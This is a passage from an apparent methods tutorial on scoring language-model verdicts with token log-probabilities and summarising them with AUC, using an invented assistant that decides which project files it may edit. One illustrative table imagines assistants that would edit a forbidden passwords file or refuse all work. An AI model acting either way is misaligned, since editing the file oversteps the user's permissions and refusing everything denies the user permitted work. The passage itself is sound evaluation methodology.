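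Jayakumar and Thilak prove that comparing the highest logit in each set always gives the same verdict as the first token under greedy decoding, provided that token is in one of the sets. Summing the probabilities in each set doesn't guarantee this. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.25 and "no" 0.10, greedy decoding outputs "Yes", but the negative answers sum to 0.35. If the first token is in neither set, neither method is guaranteed to match the model's answer.

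A set of tokens can also be too broad. Gulati and Wunder found that a loose rule, accepting any token that began with "no", matched 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". They compared this rule with exact matching for three models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Across the six cases, the AUC differed by at most about 0.001 (0.6956 and 0.6946), presumably because the prompt had asked for YES or NO and hardly any of the stray tokens had appreciable probability.

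That result may not carry over to other verdict words. A rule that accepts any token beginning with "in" would also count "Incorrect", "Invalid" and "Inappropriate" as votes for In, and a model might well use one of these words to reject an option. Exact matching avoids this problem and has no drawback.

A verdict that takes up several tokens needs a different calculation. The probability of a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

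$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The experimenter supplies the verdict's text and reads the log-probability of each token as the model processes it. *JET* obtains its token probabilities this way, normalizing over the whole vocabulary and using none of the settings that reshape a distribution for sampling. Each extra token can only lower the summed log-probability, so a three-token verdict starts at a disadvantage against a one-token verdict. This is likely to affect the meaningless verdict words used as a control, because a tokenizer will probably split an invented word. It helps to check the splits beforehand and choose pairs of equal length, ideally one token each.

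### The probability outside the verdicts

Because the normaliser cancels, the margin doesn't show how much probability the model puts on tokens other than the verdicts. If the spellings of In have a total probability of 0.008 and those of Out 0.002, normalising over the two gives In a probability of 0.8 and a margin of $\log 4$, about 1.4, close to the 1.5 of deploy.yml. But 99 per cent of the probability is on other tokens, so the 0.8 applies only to the 1 per cent of replies that would begin with a verdict.

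For this reason Mills and colleagues compute the total probability on the verdict tokens as well as the normalised score, and plot it for the models they study. In the notation used here it is

$$p_{\text{verdict}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in I \cup O} e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where the lower sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For style.css it is 0.94. With only "In" and "Out" in the sets it would be 0.72, a hint that some spellings are missing.

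It is better to report the median and lowest totals separately for the two gold labels than to average over all options, because the total may differ between members and non-members. For example, the model might respond to a question about secrets.env with a warning about passwords, but to a question about charts.py with a plain verdict. Part of the difference between the two margins could then reflect how the model tends to phrase warnings.

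When the total is low, printing the ten most probable tokens for a few prompts usually shows why. The model may be starting with a polite phrase, a formatting mark or its reasoning. A stricter instruction, a prefilled opening or an extra spelling may fix this, but all the options then need to be run again. Dropping the options with low totals would change the set being tested and might remove the hardest cases.

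### When the first token is not the answer

The first token of a reply may not contain the verdict. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which used token probabilities to grade research articles, warned that the first token might belong to a preliminary comment. Using the first token has worked in other settings. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five lettered choices and took the first generated token as the answer. They report that reading the probabilities of the letters in open models gave equivalent results.

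In more recent work, Jayakumar and Thilak found that two ways of reading a yes or no from InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, gave different answers. One used the logits at the first position, and the other used a program to search up to six generated tokens. The model's replies did not begin with the answer token, so the program found the answer later in the text. Their theorem still holds because it concerns only the first token.

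The two methods can use opposite ends of a long reply. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, extracts verdicts with a program that tries six patterns in turn, starting with a boxed verdict, and stops at the first pattern that matches. If that pattern matches more than once, the program uses the last match, because the paper treats a model's final statement as the one it has committed to. So if a judge starts with "Correct", then finds a mistake and ends with a boxed "INCORRECT", the program records "incorrect" as the verdict, whatever the probabilities at the first token.

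A very high probability on the first token may also be a poor guide to the content of the reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to mathematics problems with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one token, but its solutions were about as accurate when they began with the others. For the base version, accuracy fell from 70 per cent with the most likely token to 55 per cent with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned model's strong preference for one token seems to have been mostly stylistic, though these tokens opened solutions and were not verdicts.

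The word "In" is prone to this problem because it often begins an ordinary sentence. A model about to write "In this project, the assistant may not edit export.py" puts a high probability on the same token as a model about to accept the file, so the total probability on the verdict tokens would be high in both cases. To catch such cases, the experimenter can let the model generate full replies for a random sample of options, extract the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance, and compare them with the signs of the margins. The experimenter should count replies without a verdict separately.

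### Access to log-probabilities

Log-probabilities give the same margin as raw logits, so the raw logits are not necessary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but services that host models return them only for a short list of the most probable tokens at each position, or not at all.

*Log probabilities*, a documentation page from Together AI, which hosts open models, describes a typical interface. A request with `logprobs` set to 1 returns the log-probability of every output token and a field for alternatives. In the page's example, that field contains only the token the model chose. This is enough to send uncertain cases to a stronger model, which is the page's purpose, but calculating a margin requires the log-probabilities of both verdicts, so the experimenter needs a longer list of alternatives. The page gives no maximum length for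 this list. Its first example also turns off the model's reasoning, so the answer starts at the first output token. Together AI advises against comparing log-probabilities across model families because the same confidence can mean different things in different families.

Published information about access to large commercial models' log-probabilities is patchy and changing. In June 2025, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT returned log-probabilities for at most five tokens per position and that Gemini returned none. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) read the top 20 from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Gulati and Wunder also treat 20 as the typical limit. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, had no logits for its commercial models and asked them to state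 a firm's probability of default as a percentage. Access can differ between models from the same company, so a report should name the exact model, the date and the number of tokens returned.

Without log-probabilities, the experimenter has only a stated number, as in that study, or the printed verdict, which can be a poor substitute. Gulati and Wunder had Qwen2.5 7B judge its own GSM8K solutions. Scoring those judgments by the sampled word alone gave an AUC of 0.582, while scoring them by the verdict probabilities gave 0.873.

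### Verdicts missing from the list

A short list of top tokens may omit one verdict or both. Gulati and Wunder tested how much this matters by recomputing their scores from only the 20 or 40 most probable tokens. If neither verdict was among them, they assigned a neutral score of 0.5. This happened in two of the six cases, for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in each. AUC changed by less than 0.0001 in every case.

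In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) asked models whether the notes an AI agent writes for its own later use follow from the conversations behind them, and read the probabilities of yes and no. They widened the list of returned tokens to 100 and set their software to reject a request if the server could not supply that many. For 84 to 99 per cent of the scores from Gemma 4 31B, the less likely answer was still not on the list.

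Their rules for incomplete lists are stricter than assigning a default score of 0.5, which would put a failed readout in the middle of the ranking, where it would look like an uncertain judgment. If neither verdict appears in the list, they exclude the case and count it as a scoring error. If only one appears, they keep the score but record separately that its exact margin is unknown.

When one verdict is missing, the list still gives a lower limit on the size of the margin. Suppose In has a log-probability close to 0 and the last of the 20 listed tokens has −14. Every unlisted spelling of Out must then be at −14 or below. If there are three such spellings, the margin must favor In by at least $14 - \log 3$, or about 12.9.

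Liu and Zhao recovered exact probabilities from the full vocabulary for 120 of the Gemma cases to check what their extraction had lost. The losing verdict had a median probability of $10^{-10}$, and using the exact values changed none of the 120 decisions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the exact values changed 1 of 33 decisions, in a case with a margin of only 0.03. The near-certain verdicts therefore came from the model rather than the extraction.

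This check covers decisions but not rankings. If the missing verdict is given the log-probability of the last listed token, the margin depends partly on which unrelated token came hundredth, so two options with true margins of 20 and 25 could end up in either order. To compute an AUC from such a model, an experimenter needs log-probabilities for the full vocabulary or has to treat those options as tied.

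### Scores near the endpoints

Extreme scores are common even when nothing is missing. Gulati and Wunder measured the share of their normalised probabilities that were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, which corresponds to margins beyond about ±3.9. The share ranged from 68 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to 96 per cent for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K.

Scores near an endpoint can still differ. Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K took 144 distinct values, and the most common value appeared 64 times. The scores had an AUC of 0.848, so the differences among those near an endpoint must have carried much of the information about which answers were right. The probe had an AUC of 0.879 on the same answers and beat the verdict probabilities in five of the six cases.

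Storing the scores as probabilities can erase such differences. A 32-bit number cannot represent values between about 0.99999994 and 1, so any margin above roughly 17.3, whether 18 or 40, becomes a probability of exactly 1. The format is much more precise for probabilities near 0, where margins of −18 and −40 remain distinct, so the loss affects only the options that the model accepts most firmly. Liu and Zhao record both the normalised probability and the margin, which they call the log-odds, and use the log-odds for every threshold and comparison because it keeps near-ties distinct.

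Taking logarithms cannot restore precision that the model's arithmetic has lost. Many models compute their logits in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits of 21.4 and 16.3 become 21.375 and 16.25, so a margin of 5.1 becomes 5.125. This rounding hardly matters for eight files, but with thousands of options many will share a margin by accident, and ties count as one half in the AUC. *Reading Is Not Using* found the bf16 spacing coarser than several of the effects it studied, so it recomputed the logits of its three answers (buy, hold and sell) from the final hidden state in 32-bit arithmetic.

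Users of a hosted model cannot do this. The log-probability in Together AI's example, −0.39648438, equals −203/512, which bf16 can represent exactly. This suggests that the service rounds as well.

### Differences between identical runs

Sending the same prompt twice may give two different margins. Liu and Zhao ran every scoring job twice and compared the results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the median difference was about 0.2 to 0.5. On their two dense models, which use the whole network for every token, it was about $10^{-8}$. The mixture-of-experts model probably varies more because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the rest of the calculation.

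A difference of this size seldom changes a verdict if the margins are large, as they were in the study, where only 2 of the 400 agent notes had a Qwen margin between −1 and 1. But it can easily swap adjacent items in a ranking. In the invented example, charts.py and tables.py are 0.3 apart, so on such a model their order in a single run would mean little. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, and the typical gap between runs shows which differences are too small to interpret.

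### Verdicts after written reasoning

All of these readouts take the verdict before the model writes any reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and an experimenter can also ask for it. The verdict probabilities then depend on that reasoning as well as on the question.

*Cherry-pick Override* shows how strong this dependence can be. Its second attempt read the probabilities at the token that begins the verdict in the model's structured output, where the verdict words were alternatives. The output format put a reasoning field before the verdict. Across 279 responses, the printed verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. CONFLICTING was the second most likely verdict in only one response, and in all 57 cases of the error under study, it was not among the 20 most likely tokens. The model had already stated its conclusion in the reasoning field,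 and the verdict token repeated it. We therefore cannot tell from these probabilities whether the model came close to another verdict while reasoning.

In symbols, such a readout gives $p(\text{In} \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is one particular piece of reasoning. The probability that the model would end up at In covers all the reasoning it might have written:

$$p(\text{In} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{In} \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{In} \mid x, r_i)$$

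The sum has far too many terms to compute, but the average on the right estimates it from $n$ sampled pieces of reasoning. If the probabilities of the two verdicts don't add up to 1, the experimenter normalises them first. If seven of ten samples give In a probability of 0.9999 and the other three give it 0.0001, the average is 0.70, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. Any single sample would have given a margin of about +9.2 or −9.2.

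The score should be the average of the probabilities, not of the margins. The ten margins average 3.7, which would correspond to a probability of 0.975, even though three of the ten samples reached the opposite verdict. This error grows as the individual readouts become more extreme.

When every readout is close to 0 or 1, averaging them amounts to counting votes. Ten samples then give only about eleven distinct scores, and an estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.14. Separating options with similar scores takes many more samples, and the model has to generate separate reasoning for each one.

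The samples must also vary, because unanimous samples leave the options tied near 0 or 1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* told GPT-4o to choose one option 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and called it 200 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It chose the 70 per cent option every time. Following an instruction to be random differs from reasoning about a file, but the result shows that samples can be unanimous even where a spread might be expected.

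Scores from the two answer orders, "In or Out" and "Out or In", should be averaged as margins rather than probabilities, so that a fixed preference for one position cancels. With sampled reasoning, the experimenter first averages the probabilities within each order, then converts each average to a margin and takes the mean of the two margins as the option's score.

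## Summarising the scores with the area under the ROC curve

Once each option has a score, the experimenter can compare the scores with the gold labels. The usual summary of this comparison is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The experimenter can compute AUC by counting pairs of options or by measuring the area under the curve, and both methods give the same number.

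### Counting pairs

Take every pair that consists of one member and one non-member. A pair counts 1 if the member has the higher margin, 0 if the non-member does, and one half if they tie. AUC is the average over all the pairs. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the formula, written here for margins:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \left( \mathbb{1}[m_i > m_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[m_i = m_j] \right)$$

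Here $P$ is the set of $n_+$ members, $N$ is the set of $n_-$ non-members, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In the invented example, four permitted files and four forbidden ones make 16 pairs. The three highest-scoring permitted files score above all four forbidden files, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. The fourth, style.css, has a margin of 2.6, which is higher than those of database.py, deploy.yml and secrets.env but lower than export.py's 3.1. So 15 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUC is 0.9375. The printed answers were right for four of the eight files.

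For thousands of options it is faster to rank them all from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the members, $R_+$:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{R_+ - n_+(n_+ + 1)/2}{n_+ n_-}$$

The permitted files have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 25. Subtracting 10 leaves 15, and dividing by 16 gives 0.9375 again. The numerator, 15, is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Tied options each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

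### Measuring the area

At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of members that score high enough to be classified as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that do. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest.

For the eight files, the curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold excludes everything. Each permitted file moves it up by 0.25 and each forbidden file moves it right by 0.25. It climbs to 0.75 on the first three files, moves right at export.py, climbs to 1 at style.css and then runs along the top to the corner. The area under it is $0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.9375$.

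The area under the curve matches the pair count because each step to the right represents one non-member, and the curve's height at that step is the share of members that score above it. Scores unrelated to the labels give a diagonal line and an AUC of 0.5, apart from random variation.

The model's forced choice is a single point on the curve. For the eight files it is the top right-hand corner, where every file counts as in. An experimenter who has only the printed words can still compute an AUC by scoring In as 1 and Out as 0, but most pairs may then be ties, and the result works out as

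$$\text{AUC}_{\text{words}} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

which is the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members. For the eight files this is 0.5. An AUC from printed words therefore depends on the model's threshold, and an AUC from margins does not.

### Changes that leave AUC the same

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every margin or doubling them all keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Rounding the margins can change it, because rounding creates ties. The table below shows what happens when all eight margins are lowered by the same amount and the forced-choice threshold stays at zero.

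| Change to every margin | AUC | Files the model calls In | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9375 | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2.4 lower | 0.9375 | 5 | 7 of 8 |
| 4 lower | 0.9375 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| 10 lower | 0.9375 | 0 | 4 of 8 |

These four models would behave very differently as coding assistants. The first would edit the passwords file, and the last would refuse to do any work. They all have the same AUC, so a high AUC is no evidence about where a model sets the threshold between in and out.

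Measures that use a fixed threshold can rank an uninformative method above a useful one. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct, and includes a baseline that calls every answer correct. Since 81 per cent of the answers were correct, the baseline had an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, with recall, another name for the true-positive rate.) The best real method had a lower F1 score, 0.84, but a much higher AUC, 0.88 compared with 0.50 for the baseline.

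### Pooling options from several questions

An experiment usually has many questions, each with its own set of options. The experimenter can compute an AUC for each question and average them, which gives the *within-question AUC*, or put all the options together and compute one *pooled AUC*. Either can be much higher than the other.

Suppose a second user gives a similar instruction about eight other files, and the model's margins are the same as before but all 4 lower. The permitted files have margins of 1.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −1.4, and the forbidden ones have −0.9, −1.8, −2.5 and −3.3. Each question alone still has an AUC of 0.9375. Pooling them gives eight members, eight non-members and 64 pairs:

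| Member from | Non-member from | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| first question | first question | 15 of 16 |
| second question | second question | 15 of 16 |
| first question | second question | 16 of 16 |
| second question | first question | 1 of 16 |

The total is 47 of 64, so the pooled AUC is 0.734. The model orders the files under each instruction as well as before, but a permitted file in the second question almost always scores below a forbidden file in the first.

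Suppose two questions have four options each. In the first, three options are in, one is out, and all four have a margin of 2. In the second, one option is in, three are out, and all four have a margin of 0. Every in-out pair within a question is a tie, so the within-question AUC is 0.5. Pooling the questions gives 16 in-out pairs. Nine of the ten pairs that cross the questions are correct, and the six ties count as half each, so the pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. It is higher only because the question with more members has the higher margin, since the margins don't distinguish between options within either question.

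Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that covers both cases:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of member–non-member pairs in which both options come from the same question, and the two AUCs on the right are computed from same-question pairs and different-question pairs. In the first case, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the different-question AUC is 17/32. In the second, $\lambda$ is 3/8 and the different-question AUC is 9/10.

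The fraction $\lambda$ shrinks quickly as questions are added. If all $k$ questions have the same number of members and the same number of non-members, $\lambda$ is $1/k$. With 100 questions, only one pair in a hundred compares options from the same question, which is the comparison most experimenters want. If each question contributes a single option, $\lambda$ is zero because no two options share a question.

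Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this effect for a score based on logits. They had five reasoning models answer mathematics and science questions many times each, and scored each response by the average gap between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token. They then used the AUC to test whether correct responses score higher than incorrect ones, so responses take the place of options. The pooled AUC was 0.799, but the AUC was 0.583 for responses to the same question and 0.801 for responses to different questions. On average, 99.05 per cent of the pairs of correct and incorrect responses came from different questions, so the pooled AUC mostly reflected how well the score separated easy questions from hard ones.

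Bulut found a starker case when he repeated a published type of experiment. A probe reads a model's hidden state just after the model starts solving a mathematics problem and predicts whether the solution will be correct. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496, about chance. The two figures come from different subsets of the data because only 22 problems had enough successes and failures to calculate the second, but those problems included 94 per cent of all the failures.

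Bulut also shows that a score can reach such AUCs without using the response being scored. He scored each of 192,315 published solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. That score had a pooled AUC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier studies reported for probes.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also reverse a comparison between methods. This happened in a test by Wang and colleagues of whether grammatical sentences score higher than ungrammatical ones, using either the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens or a probe on the hidden states. Their Dutch sentences came in matched pairs that differ only slightly, so the share of pairs in the right order is a within-question AUC with two options per question.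 For Gemma-2-9B, log-probability scored 0.86 on the matched pairs and the probe 0.84. When all the sentences were pooled, log-probability fell to 0.63 and the probe to 0.73. The three other models showed the same reversal. The pattern matches the first invented case, probably because a sentence's log-probability depends heavily on its words and topic, which are nearly constant within a pair but vary between pairs.

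For set membership, the within-question AUC measures whether the model ranks the options in each set correctly, and the pooled AUC comes closer to measuring whether one threshold could work for every set. Both are worth reporting, because a pooled value well below the within-question value suggests that margins shift up or down between questions, while one well above it suggests that the scores track which questions have many members.

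One decision in computing the within-question average is how to weight the questions. Equal weighting counts a question with one member and one non-member as much as a question with a hundred pairs, even though the first question's AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Weighting by the number of pairs gives more weight to large, balanced sets. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the logit gap had a within-question AUC of 0.615 with equal weights and 0.583 with pair weights.

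The second decision is how to handle questions whose options are all in or all out. Their AUC is undefined because they have no pairs of one option that is in and one that is out. Zhou and colleagues excluded them, which left 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. With sets, the within-question AUC therefore doesn't measure whether a model can reject every option when none belongs. The experimenter has to measure that from the verdicts and report it separately.

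### Ties and coarse scores

The half credit for ties matters little when margins take thousands of values, but some scores take very few. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked models to classify texts and state their confidence as a percentage. On SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same tendency. The probabilities of the label tokens, unlike the percentages the models wrote out, showed no such clustering.

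Coarse scores can raise or lower the AUC. Suppose the model's stated confidence in each of the eight invented files were its two-way probability, rounded. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 gives export.py and style.css the same value, 0.95, so the only wrong pair becomes a tie and the AUC rises to 15.5/16, or 0.969. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 ties export.py with three permitted files and database.py with style.css. That leaves 11 correct pairs, four ties and one wrong pair, so the AUC falls to 13/16, or 0.8125.

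Software must also handle ties correctly. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw a ROC curve through a group of tied options: placing the members first, placing the non-members first, or drawing a straight line across the group. In the example rounded to 0.1, these give AUCs of 0.9375, 0.6875 and 0.8125. Only the straight line agrees with the half-credit rule. A program that sorts the scores and leaves ties in file order could produce any of these values, depending on that order. The formula in *ChainUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating the confidence of language models, has no term for ties. Taken literally, it would give a constant score an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

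Merdjanovska and colleagues show how much the way a curve's points are joined can affect a related measure, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. This curve plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a system rejects its least confident ones. One of their methods asked the model four times and used the level of agreement as the confidence, which gave very few distinct confidence values. This method ranked first of five when the points were joined with straight lines, with an area of 0.808, but last when they were joined with steps, with an area of 0.683. They recommend steps because no threshold can achieve the intermediate points on the straight lines. That advice does not apply to the ROC curve, where straight lines give ties their half credit.

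A score with more distinct values does not necessarily have a higher AUC. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3-32B's stated confidences separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.661. The probability of the label token takes many more values, but its AUC was 0.623. Merdjanovska and colleagues also combined stated confidences with token probabilities by averaging the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This gave at least 630 distinct values on each dataset but raised the AUC only to 0.670. The main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds. On SST-2, reaching 98 per cent accuracy meant rejecting 39.7 per cent of the answers with the stated confidences and 28.1 per cent with the averaged ones.

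### Values below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that non-members tend to outscore members. Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so an AUC of 0.1 contains as much information as one of 0.9.

An AUC below 0.5 is a reason to check the code first. Subtracting the log-probabilities in the wrong order, or reading A as In when the prompt defined it as Out, reverses every pair. If the code is correct, the reversal may be real, as in Laubrock's study of human and AI texts. Wang and colleagues found a mild reversal in Russian, where average log-probability had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.47 for all four models they tested, so ungrammatical sentences tended to be slightly more probable than grammatical ones. Probes on the same models reached 0.58 to 0.65, which shows that the hidden states contained usable information that the sentence probabilities did not reflect.

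Chance can also produce a low value, especially in small sets. Four members and four non-members can appear in 70 orders. If all were equally likely, 31 of them would give an AUC below 0.5 and 12 would give 0.25 or less. If an experimenter reverses the scores whenever the AUC is below 0.5, random scores for a set of this size will have an average AUC of 0.675 instead of 0.5. The experimenter has to fix the direction before seeing the gold labels, or choose it on some questions and test it on others.

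Averaging can hide reversals too. If the model ranks the options perfectly on half the questions and backwards on the other half, the average within-question AUC is 0.5, the same as if every option had tied. A histogram of the per-question AUCs distinguishes the two cases.

### Confidence intervals

An AUC from a small sample is imprecise. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the best method had an AUC of 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 0.89) on 10,541 questions from one dataset, and 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) on 164 questions from another.

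The *bootstrap* is a common way to get such an interval. The experimenter draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

When options come in sets, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, each with all its options. Options in one question share an instruction, a topic and any general lean towards In or Out, so eight files from one project contain less information than eight files from eight projects. If we copied every option in the data ten times, the AUC would not change, but a bootstrap over options would count the copies as new data and make the interval about three times narrower. Resampling by question avoids this. Zhou and colleagues and Bulut both compute their intervals this way. Bulut's pooled AUC of 0.849 came from 1,024 attempts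 at 128 problems, and its interval still ran from 0.735 to 0.919.

The number of questions therefore limits the precision. For random scores on a question with four members and four non-members, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The mean over 50 such questions has a standard error of 0.03, so a mean between 0.44 and 0.56 would be consistent with random scores. With only one question, as in the eight-file example, we can't resample questions, but we can still calculate that two of the 70 possible orders have an AUC of 0.9375 or more, a probability of about 3 per cent under random ordering. This result applies only to those eight files and doesn't show how the model would do on another instruction.

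To compare two prompts or two models, the experimenter should compute both AUCs on each resampled set of questions and use the differences to form an interval. Some questions are hard for every method, and their effect largely cancels in the difference. Zhou and colleagues used paired intervals to compare same-question and different-question pairs over 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. The different-question AUC was higher in all 60, but the interval excluded zero in only 47.

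### The dispute over class imbalance

In many real sets, non-members far outnumber members. For example, a user might give an assistant access to four files in a project of several hundred. Researchers disagree about whether to use AUC in such cases or the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes.

Suppose the project in the example has nine more files like each of the four forbidden ones, with the same margins, so that 4 files are permitted and 40 are forbidden. The AUC is still 0.9375, because each forbidden file scores below the same permitted files as before. But a threshold low enough to accept style.css now also accepts export.py and the nine files like it. Precision at that threshold falls from 4/5 to 4/14, so most of the files the assistant would edit are forbidden.

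Saito and Rehmsmeier argue from cases like this that the precision–recall plot is more informative than the ROC plot. In their simulations, a classifier that found 500 of 1,000 positives also accepted about 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it accepted about 1,600, so its precision fell from about 75 to 25 per cent while its ROC curve stayed the same. They also tested programs that search for microRNA genes on data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. One program had an AUC of 0.886 but an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.054.

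Random scores have an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the share of positives in the data, but their precision–recall area is about equal to that share, here 0.008. The precision–recall area of 0.054 is therefore more than six times the chance level, although a user of the program would still get mostly false alarms. A precision–recall area is hard to interpret without the share of positives.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that the precision–recall area is better for imbalanced data. They show that both areas average the false-positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the positives:

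$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - \pi_-\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right]$$

AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, $\pi_-$ is the share of negatives and $P(s > t)$ is the share of all items that score above the threshold $t$. This last share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives errors there more weight. Swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top.

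For example, one ranking of the original eight files puts secrets.env first, then the four permitted files, then the other three forbidden ones. Another puts three permitted files first, then all four forbidden files, then the remaining permitted file, style.css. Each has four wrong pairs and an AUC of 0.75. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve, is 0.68 for the first and 0.88 for the second. An experimenter worried about forbidden edits would also consider the first ranking worse, but because of how serious the error is, which doesn't depend on the number of forbidden files.

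McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two measures by which kind of error is worse. The precision–recall area suits tasks where false positives are worse, such as picking molecules for costly laboratory tests. AUC suits tasks where missing a positive is worse, and comparisons of models with no particular use in mind. They show that the precision–recall area can favour groups with a higher share of positives. In a simulation with two groups, 5 and 1 per cent positive, selecting models by that area improved the ranking mainly in the 5 per cent group. Pooled sets may have a similar problem, because questions with a large share of members would influence the result most.

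Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) also defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They attribute the case against it to a misunderstanding of how ROC and precision–recall plots differ. The older advice to prefer precision–recall curves for imbalanced data is still common. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation, and *ChainUQ* (2026) describes the area under the precision–recall curve as particularly informative for highly skewed data.

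The two sides agree on the mathematics and mostly answer different questions. AUC is better for finding out whether a model ranks members above non-members, because it doesn't depend on how many non-members the experimenter included. We need precision at the real ratio of members to non-members to predict how many of the accepted options will be wrong in use. Critics complain that AUC looks too high on imbalanced data, and McDermott and colleagues reply that the level of a measure is irrelevant when comparing models. This defence is weaker when a researcher presents a single high AUC as evidence that a model knows a set, because that argument depends on the level.

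### Tournaments when no scores are available

In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) propose a method that needs only the model's text answers. They show the model two items at a time and ask which is more likely to be positive, then use the Elo rating system from chess to turn the results into a ranking.

Every item starts with a rating of about 1,000. If items A and B have ratings $e_A$ and $e_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

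$$P(e_A, e_B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes by $32 \times (w_A - P)$, where $w_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. If both items are rated 1,000, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If an item rated 1,100 loses to one rated 900, it drops about 24 points, because the result was less expected. The final ratings are the scores used to compute the AUC.

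Each item takes part in one comparison per round. Yoon and colleagues tried pairing items at random, pairing those that earlier comparisons had linked least closely, and using the Swiss system, which pairs items with similar ratings. Random pairing did surprisingly well. The AUC stopped improving after 10 to 20 rounds, so 1,000 items would take 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, compared with 499,500 for every possible pair.

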